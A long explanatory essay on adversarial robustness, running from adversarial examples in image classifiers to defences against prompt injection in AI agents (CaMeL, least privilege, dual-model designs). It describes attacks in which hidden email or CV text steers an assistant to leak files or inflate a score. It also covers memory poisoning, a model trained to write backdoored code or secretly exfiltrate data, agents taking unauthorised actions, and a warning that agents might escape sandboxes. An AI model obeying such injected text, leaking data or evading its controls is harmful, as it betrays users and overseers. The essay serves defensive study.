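Pope is mainly interested in alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the values their developers intend. He argues that training a model involves no adversary. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will find the 1% that work and use those, until the product blocks almost none. But nothing in the training process will learn to defeat a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time, so the developers have nearly solved their problem.

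He then grants that the situation changes once a model is in use, because some users will search for inputs that make it misbehave. He notes that ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. His objection therefore does not weaken the luggage scanner example. The contrast between a 99% success rate that collapses and one that lasts clearly shows why resistance and reliability need separate treatment.

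Yudkowsky's defenders have tried to show that training is adversarial too. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* suggests that developers are in an adversarial position once one of their safety assumptions is false, because they would then prefer their AI to be less powerful. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues along similar lines, but concedes that many people find Yudkowsky's talk of "weird selection forces" unconvincing. Others replied that even if the training process is not an adversary, the AI it produces might be. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he hopes that developers can avoid creating one. This dispute matters a great deal for alignment but has little bearing on deliberate manipulation by people such as smugglers.

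Pope also doubts that good values require perfect resistance. He writes that extreme pain or hunger could make anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. People take care to avoid being tortured, and an AI that knew its own weaknesses could take similar care to avoid inputs that would corrupt it. That might help a system that controls what it reads, but a luggage scanner has to scan every bag, and an email assistant that didn't open messages from strangers would be of limited use. Pope says that the chatbots of 2023 could not yet do anything to make themselves more resistant.

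He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children. One commenter on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* replied that it does help with the part of raising children that concerns their intelligence and independence of mind. The commenter recommended designing the curriculum carefully, with enough examples that students reliably infer the correct rule.

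Security specialists have their own reasons to think the comparison holds. Schneier (2023) points out in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that a model, however unusual its mathematics, is still software on a networked computer. He expects people to break into such systems mostly through these conventional parts. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has spent years attacking machine learning models, presented the history of that work to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale.

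Pope writes that in security and rocket science, things usually get harder as they get bigger, whereas larger machine learning models learn faster and become more robust. If that includes robustness against people who search for flaws, designers could get resistance to manipulation by building better models, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's separate goal would be unnecessary. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead concludes from attacks on superhuman game-playing systems and on language models that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average-case capability.

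## The view that manipulation exploits ordinary error

On one view, better models will also be more resistant to manipulation, because an attacker who can only choose inputs has to find one that the model already gets wrong. He cannot add mistakes to a finished model, so each one the developers remove leaves him fewer to find. Accidents and attacks would then arise from the same errors, and the remedy for both would be a more accurate model that generalises better, meaning that it copes with inputs unlike those it trained on. The best evidence for this view comes from image classifiers, although the first discoveries seemed to count against it.

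### The discovery of adversarial examples

By 2013 neural networks led the field in recognising images, and researchers generally assumed that a change too small to see would not alter a network's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that it could. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that satisfies

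$$f(x+r) = l \quad\text{and}\quad x+r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where the second condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between black and white. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they used an optimisation program that weighed the size of the change against the network's loss on the label they wanted.

Szegedy and colleagues' program found slight alterations that made every network they studied misclassify every image they tried. AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. The researchers called such images "adversarial examples".

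One of the networks Szegedy and colleagues tested read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial changes of about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the attack, caused errors on only 5% of images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit, which makes them seem like a separate problem from ordinary error.

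Two of their other findings fit the idea of a single problem better. Images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different images, though the rate varied from 2% to 87% between pairs of digit classifiers. This suggested that the mistakes were not just quirks of one network. When they added adversarial examples to a small network's training data, its error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard method they cited. The gain was small and they called the result preliminary, but it suggested that work on one kind of error could reduce the other.

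### What errors in noise imply

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples lie about as close to ordinary images as we should expect, given how often classifiers fail on noisy images.

Their argument starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. Add random noise to each of its $n$ colour values, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Now suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall, and stands at distance $d$ from the photograph. The noise pushes the photograph in many directions at once, but only the part of the push that points straight at the wall can carry it across. That part also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, however many colour values there are. The error rate in noise is therefore

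$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is $2.33s$ from the photograph. The noisy copies themselves are much further away, typically about $s\sqrt{n}$, because each of the $n$ colour values adds about $s^2$ to the squared length of the noise. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, that distance is about $388s$.

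| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length, as a multiple of that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2.33s$ | 167 |
| 1 in a million | $4.75s$ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | $6.00s$ | 65 |

The effect is weaker for smaller images. In Ford and colleagues' example, with 3,072 values and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is a little more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

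This calculation supports the view that manipulation and ordinary error are one problem. Random noise puts 1% of the copies in the same error region that an attacker reaches deliberately. The attacker needs a much smaller change because he moves the input directly towards that region. If developers shrink the region, he needs a larger change to reach it.

Lowering the error rate in noise moves the nearest error only a little further away. Cutting the rate from one in a hundred to one in a million removes 99.99% of the failures in noise but only doubles the distance an attacker must cover. To push the nearest error out to $38.8s$, still a tenth of the typical noise length, the classifier would need an error rate of about $10^{-329}$, which no test could confirm. A classifier can therefore fail in noise too rarely for any user to notice and still have an error close to the original input.

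The formula suggests that accuracy in stronger noise is a more promising target. At a fixed error rate, $d$ grows in proportion to $s$, so a classifier that keeps its 1% error rate in noise twice as strong has its nearest error twice as far away. This is hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a network on small photographs with strong added noise, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same level of noise.

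### Whether real classifiers behave this way

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so its predictions could have been badly wrong. To check it, Ford and colleagues tested several classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the formula's predictions.

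The fit is looser for some images. A classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one reasonably close to that, at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance calculated for poodle errors.

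If the starting image is itself noisy, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality replaces the flatness assumption. If a share $\mu$ of noisy copies are errors, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This holds for an error region of any shape, and a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the bound allows. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier proved a similar link between the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error for one simple artificial dataset.

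Training experiments mostly supported this view. Networks trained on attacks also handled random noise better, and networks trained on noise became moderately harder to attack. Several published defences that attackers had already broken did not help with noise either, so a simple noise test would have exposed them. But one digit classifier trained against attacks resisted small changes without doing any better in noise. And on images with very low contrast, training against attacks cut accuracy from about 85% to 55%. Errors from noise and from small attacks seem closely related, but not every kind of ordinary error is related to them.

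*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) raises a more direct difficulty for this view. If manipulation exploits ordinary errors, adversarial errors should resemble them. In a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data, the classifier's ordinary test errors lay near the true border between classes, where people also struggle. Its adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. However, when Kindermans and Staats allowed only altered images that the task itself could have produced, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Training with random noise had a similar effect, and the errors that remained looked like ordinary ones.

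The "ordinary error" in Ford and colleagues' argument has to include errors on noisy images, which a test on clean photographs does not measure. A model with 99% accuracy on clean photographs may still fail often on noisy ones.

### Patterns that people do not see

The geometry explains how close the errors are but not why classifiers make them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that attackers exploit something the classifier has learned correctly. Developers train it for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that helps predict the label. A person recognises a cat by its ears and tail, but a faint pixel pattern that usually accompanies cats is just as useful to a classifier if it predicts equally well.

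They made this precise for a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

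A "non-robust" feature meets the first condition but not the second. It predicts the label well until someone tampers with it.

To show that classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new label at random for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that label, and saved the altered image with the new label. A picture labelled "cat" might therefore still look like a dog to a person. They then trained a fresh classifier on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally.

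In a stricter version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled a cat, for example. The visible patterns now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the classifier still scored 43.7% on normal photographs. The tiny alterations must have carried real information about what cats look like to a classifier. They also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the patterns that an attack-resistant classifier used. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier that resisted attacks much better.

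This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns, so an attacker who alters those patterns can fool all of them.

Ilyas and colleagues agree with Ford's team that attacks need no mysterious flaw, but their explanation counts against the view that accuracy is the cure. If they are right, attackers exploit the same patterns that make the classifier accurate, so a developer who pursues accuracy alone has no reason to give those patterns up. Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that vulnerability will remain an issue unless developers explicitly discourage models from using such patterns. They also describe an artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly resistant classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, vulnerable one instead. This is close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's conclusion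 that designers must aim specifically for resistance.

Not every attack works through predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of trained weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such cases exist. Bugs look more like ordinary error, so better training might remove them even if the predictive patterns remained.

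### Attackers who need not be subtle

Most of this research limits the attacker to small changes in an image that someone else has chosen. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers face this limit. They looked for a product or service whose attackers could succeed only with changes nobody can see, and did not find a convincing one.

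Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to try to get past a copyright filter, because his viewers will put up with it. A spammer designs his image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The wind also knocks signs down, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks.

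The best argument for treating manipulation as ordinary error may be that an attacker who can submit any input doesn't need an invisible distortion if the system already fails on something he can easily obtain. *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) reports how well its detector finds different prohibited items in X-rayed luggage, using average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed items and false alarms. Handcuffs score 0.981 and guns 0.958, but knives score 0.820. A smuggler who read those figures would have reason to pack a knife rather than a gun. If the developers made the detector better at finding knives, it would catch more of them, whether people had forgotten about them or were trying to smuggle them.

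Hossain and colleagues also treat attacks as one more kind of variation. They list adversarial perturbations beside blur, sensor noise, hidden objects and differences between scanners, and look for features that stay the same throughout. During training they blur images, add noise and cover random areas. They then test the detector on two collections of scans it has never seen, where it finds 84.0% and 79.8% of the prohibited items. They report no test in which anyone tries to defeat it, even though they cite earlier work in which researchers designed solid objects that fooled leading detectors. (The manuscript also gives two different training lengths, so its exact scores deserve some caution.)

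The omission matters because a smuggler packs his own bag and so chooses its clutter. The paper's own theory puts an upper limit on how much performance can drop on a new collection of scans, but that limit rises as the clutter in the bags becomes less like the clutter in training.

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that attacks become ordinary variation when attackers settle on a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model. Their inputs then form a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. There is no fixed distribution to learn if attackers build each attack from the finished model. The view that manipulation and ordinary error are one problem is therefore best supported when attackers do not adapt.

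### Better models and longer reasoning

Defenders of this view now apply it to language models rather than image classifiers, and they no longer expect much from size alone. In the OpenAI paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) concede that larger-scale pre-training, the initial phase of learning from huge amounts of data, has brought "limited (if any) improvements" in robustness unless developers also train against attacks. They are more hopeful about inference-time compute, the work a model does on a question before it answers. If models reason for longer, they write, "we may be able to unlock the benefits of scale in adversarial contexts".

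The researchers did not train the models against the attacks they tested or tell the models what form an attack would take. They let the models reason for longer, which also improves performance on ordinary problems, and attackers then succeeded less often in most of the tests. Someone who thinks manipulation exploits ordinary error would expect the same change to make a model both better at mathematics and harder to manipulate.

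Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge applying laws that developers write. More time to think helps the judge apply the law to unfamiliar cases, but not if the law has loopholes, the judge doesn't know it, or the judge can't tell evidence from instructions. Where the rules were vague, attackers could rephrase a forbidden request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and longer reasoning did little to stop this.

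Later work added conditions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but robustness fell when the intermediate reasoning was exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. It predicts a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which already robust models gain the most. It also recommends at least some training on attacked data, which implies that general improvement will not be enough. The claim about capability had also become more cautious by March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) says that capability "might correlate with robustness" within a model family, but finds that the family and its training recipe matter more.

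To refute the view, researchers would need to compare models that differ in ability, or in how long they reason, but have had the same amount of training against attacks. The models that are more capable or reason longer would have to make fewer ordinary mistakes, including on noisy and reworded inputs, but still be manipulated just as often by adaptive attackers who put in the same effort. This result would show that attackers exploit errors that greater ability or longer reasoning does not remove.

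The practical advice would fail even if resistance improved with ability, if the improvement were as slow as the growth of the attacker's distance in the flat-boundary formula, because no airport could wait that long. *INFUSE*, a test of prompt injection published in October 2026, hints that resistance may even fall as ability rises. Attacks compromised OpenAI's GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. But the two models may also differ in their safety training, so this comparison alone cannot show whether ability explains the gap.

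## The view that protection belongs in the system around the model

Many security engineers assume that attackers will always be able to manipulate language models at least some of the time. They put the protection in ordinary software outside the model, which limits what a manipulated model can do. If $S$ is the set of actions this software allows, then

$$L_A(f) \le \max_{(x,y)\in A}\ \max_{a\in S}\ \ell(a,y).$$

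An attacker can't cause more harm than the worst action in $S$ would. Engineers can lower this limit by removing the dangerous actions from $S$, without knowing which inputs fool the model.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An email assistant's model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token from all of them. Nothing in this process limits the model to following instructions from the developer or the user.

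Databases had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a field such as the name box on a web form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a command. The cure is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database then treats the name as a value, even if it contains SQL.

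The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). The agency is now more pessimistic. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, one of its technical directors, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model only ever has a "next token". Developers can mark where an email begins and ends, or train the model to give the email less authority. David C recommends marking to make attacks harder, but he thinks such methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, and that prompt injection may never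 be fully mitigated.

David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he advises them to assume that a language model will remain confusable and to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to its tools. If the result would be intolerable, a language model may not suit the job.

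An attacker can also keep trying. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past a defence, even an unskilled attacker would have a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A rule in ordinary code that lets the assistant write only to people in the user's address book gives the same result on every attempt, however persuasive the email.

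### An assistant that reads and sends email

Suppose Maria, who runs a small events company, has an AI assistant that can read her mailbox, open her files and send email. A stranger sends her a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to forward her contracts to him. Without controls around the model, Maria depends entirely on the model to ignore those instructions.

The oldest remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. When Maria asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software can withhold the tool for sending email. The stranger's text may still fool the model, but the model can't send him anything. In May 2026, six agencies from five countries, including the NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which cites an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an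 example of excessive permissions. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only at start-up, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Least privilege also limits accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC asks organisations to consider what could happen if an agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its scope or fell for manipulation. An assistant without a sending tool can't leak the contracts in any of these cases.

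Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Maria's assistant does all three, and removing any one of them would stop the theft. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored column, describes a more general "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three things: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. David C repeats a simple version from an online discussion, which says that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The stranger can't open Maria's contracts, so a model reading his email shouldn't be able to either.

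But some tasks need all three. Maria might ask the assistant to find the caterer's address in his last email and send him the guest list. The assistant then has to read an outsider's text, open a private file and send a message. The next rule is therefore to keep untrusted text away from decisions about actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives Maria's request and chooses the steps. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the caterer's email and stores the address under a label. The privileged model uses the label without reading the text behind it. If someone has hidden a request for the contracts in the email, the quarantined model can't fetch them and the privileged model never reads the request.

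Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, found that an attacker can exploit this arrangement by changing a value without changing the steps. If the attacker's text makes the quarantined model return their own address, the assistant follows Maria's plan exactly and sends them the guest list.

To close the gap, the software has to track where data came from. It tags the address as coming from an outside email, and anything computed from the address inherits the tag. Before sending, it checks the tag against a policy, such as one that allows private files to go only to addresses Maria already uses.

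The caterer may have a new address, though, and no rule can determine whether it is his. The assistant therefore shows Maria the address and the file and waits for her approval, because she may recognise a mistake that the software can't.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues, who worked at Google and ETH Zurich, built these ideas into a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability here is a tag that records a value's source and who may read it. The system handles Maria's request as follows:

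1. The privileged model turns her request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before any model has read the caterer's email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags that value, follows it through the program, and checks the policy before each tool call. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks Maria.

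An email can influence the values in the program but can't add a step to it. This resembles Yudkowsky's hashed password, since the designer no longer has to assume that the model will see through every trick, but does have to assume that the interpreter is correct and the policies are sensible.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections still succeeded in Debenedetti and colleagues' evaluation. In one, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment described in a document that the attacker controlled. In the other, the assistant only quoted hotel reviews, but the benchmark's text-matching test counted this as a successful attack.

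Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the banking tasks, with and without its policy checks, and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI.

| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| RANDORI | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

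The completion rates come from only 16 tasks, each run three times without attacks, so their margins of error are wide, about 19 to 27 percentage points either way. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs also didn't finish. But the policy checks cut the number of completed tasks almost in half, while stopping the few attacks that still got through.

Fixing the plan had already stopped the attack in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, because the attacker needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include, such as a money transfer when the user had asked for a summary of recent payments. The policy checks matter in the other 47, where a normal plan contains the action and the attacker only has to change its details.

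Most of the tasks CaMeL can't do are ones where untrusted text has to determine a sensitive action. Maria can't ask it to "do whatever the caterer needs", because nobody can write the plan before reading his email. With the policy checks off, the privileged model sometimes got around this limit. When a user asked it to follow the instructions in a file, it wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which gave the attacker back the control the design had taken away.

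### What the designs of 2026 added

Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's tracking as well. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when a bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the change happens, but if the balance is high, the variable stays public and a later step can use it to reveal the balance in an email. RANDORI runs on an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps. It tests its plan in a simulated bank before running it on the real one, and it can declare in advance which untrusted values the plan may use for a sensitive action. This "endorsement" lets RANDORI complete some of the tasks that CaMeL cannot.

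Endorsement carries some risk, and both successful attacks on RANDORI exploited it. The user had asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked the attack but couldn't do the task for honest users either. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of any defence based on where data came from.

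Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything the screen might show, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An attacker still couldn't add steps, but he could use a fake button to steer the agent into a branch that suited him. Policies help little here, because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

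*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in how agents pass messages to each other. One agent often hands part of a task to another, which treats the message as its user's instructions. If the first agent includes text from an email in that message, untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction, even though both agents run CaMeL. The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, as a parameterised query does, and its interpreter blocks tool outputs from the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark.

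*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify CaMeL's plans before they run. *CARI* (2026) lists several other designs that limit agents, including Progent, which lets developers program restrictions on an agent's tools, and IsolateGPT, which runs untrusted extensions in separate compartments.

*INFUSE* reports less encouraging results for agents that type commands into a computer's shell. Neither Progent nor a simplified control in the style of CaMeL clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. Of the added defences, only a model trained to resist injection measurably improved security. The researchers adapted both controls and ported only part of CaMeL, so they limit their conclusions about them to the versions they tested. Such controls are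 also hard to apply to a shell, probably because, as with a screen, a single tool can do almost anything.

### Four failures disclosed in July 2026

Commercial agents often lack even the simpler rules. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes research published that July, mostly by security companies.

Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email and documents, because Claude's extension accepted simulated clicks as real and had no way to confirm that approval came from a person. The risk was greater for users who had turned on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking. Manifold says it told Anthropic about the flaw in May, and that the flaw was still there eight releases later.

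A second team used email to try to plant a false memory in an agent with access to the inbox. In more than half of the attempts, the agent saved the attacker's instructions without warning the user, and those instructions could influence later sessions. Tagging text with its source and requiring approval before outside text enters long-term memory would have addressed this.

PromptArmor found that connectors, which link assistants to services such as Gmail and Slack, can stop meeting the principle of least privilege as they change. It tracked 2,517 connectors, and 931 of them changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could. A user who had approved the original connector had not considered those four. The software should have checked permissions again whenever the tools changed.

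Researchers at Semgrep trained a freely available model on ten tainted examples, after which it wrote code with a hidden security hole. The fault was in the model's own weights, so this case doesn't fit The Next Web's conclusion that in all four cases the model behaved properly and the fault lay in its surroundings. None of the rules in Maria's example would reliably catch the hole, because the user had asked for code. A researcher at another firm built a model that secretly sent data out through an email tool, and a policy on recipients could have stopped that.

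The following month the NCSC issued interim advice, prompted by several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model. For higher-risk uses, it recommended a sandbox that blocks network connections by default. It also advised short-lived credentials and a way to halt an agent immediately. But it warned that agents might find weaknesses in these controls and escape, so the surrounding software needs testing too.

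### Lost usefulness, tired users and slanted summaries

The most obvious objection is that a safe assistant may not be worth having. People want an assistant that reads everything and acts on it. SC Media's column reports that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents too tightly, and that no mainstream agent framework had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. Some defenders openly accept the loss of usefulness. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs explicitly prevent agents from solving "arbitrary tasks". That restriction matters little to a company that only needs an assistant to answer delivery questions, but Maria's assistant might no longer do what she bought it for.

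Some evidence suggests that strict controls reduce task success less as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Better models may therefore make an assistant safer in practice without being harder to fool, because they write better plans and so can complete more tasks under strict controls.

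Human approval becomes less reliable when requests are frequent. Someone who has approved fifty harmless emails is likely to approve the fifty-first without reading it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this "user fatigue", and Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The usual reply is to ask less often. If the software interrupts Maria only when it is about to send a private file to an address taken from an outside email, she may see one question a week and think about it. This requires well-chosen policies, which Willison says he has trouble working out himself, even after two decades in application security.

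Other attacks work without any forbidden action. In the Hacker News discussion *CaMeL*, one reader objected that the design offers no protection when the attack is text meant to misinform someone. Suppose three caterers email Maria quotes and she asks her assistant to compare them. One caterer hides a sentence in his email telling the model to describe the other two as unreliable. The assistant reads the three emails and shows her a summary, as planned, but the summary repeats the false claim and she hires the wrong caterer.

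Tracking can show Maria only what she already knew, that the summary contains text from outside. A better design could give the quarantined model one email at a time, so that one caterer's text couldn't affect how the model describes another. A caterer could still get the model to exaggerate his own merits, but he could also do that by writing a boastful email. The reader who raised the objection considered CaMeL necessary but not sufficient, which seems fair. A slanted summary is usually less harmful than stolen emails, and Maria can read the quotes herself.

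### When the model's judgement is the product

An airport can't protect its luggage scanner in the same way. The scanner can only clear a bag or raise an alarm. Its worst error is to clear a bag with a pistol in it, but it must be able to clear bags, so the airport can't remove that action from $S$. The ceiling in the formula stays at 1, and the surrounding software doesn't protect against a wrong verdict.

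David C's own example of prompt injection has the same difficulty. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides text in his CV telling it to approve him for interview. An engineer could take away all the model's tools, allow it to return only a number from 1 to 10, and fix the plan in advance so that every applicant who scores 8 or more gets an interview. But the hidden text only has to make the model return an 8, which is a permitted output. The software can record that this text came from the applicant, but so did the rest of the CV. The recruiter could read each CV before approving its score, but then the model would save her no work.

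A spam filter decides whether to deliver a message, and the spammer only needs it to decide wrongly. The mail provider can still limit the damage after delivery, for example by opening attachments from unknown senders in an isolated program. This may stop a virus, but not an advertisement or a fraudulent invoice that the reader believes.

An airport can also add checks that don't depend on the scanner. If staff open 5% of cleared bags at random and always find what is in them, a smuggler who can fool the scanner every time will still get 95% of his bags through. The airport could open more bags, but this would require more staff and make queues longer, and staff would eventually be doing by hand much of the work the airport bought the scanner to do.

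## Does ordinary reliability predict resistance?

An airport has to let its scanner clear bags, so it depends heavily on the scanner's own resistance to manipulation. Accuracy is much easier to measure than resistance, so a buyer would like to infer resistance from accuracy. If manipulation exploits ordinary errors, this inference should be at least roughly right, because the most accurate scanners would also be the hardest to fool.

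### Printed metal in real luggage

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, came very close to running Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example as an experiment. They designed 16 small metal objects to make detection software misjudge nearby knives and scissors, printed them, and packed them in boxes with everyday belongings borrowed from staff and students. Workers put the boxes through a commercial scanner of a type common at airports and railway stations, producing 80 X-ray images. The objects did not work by hiding the blades behind metal, a method that would have revealed nothing about the software.

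Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner, but the manufacturer's detection software was a trade secret, so they trained three detectors from the research literature and gave them the images instead. In their introduction, they claim a successful attack on "a commercial X-ray security inspection system", which is more than the experiment showed.

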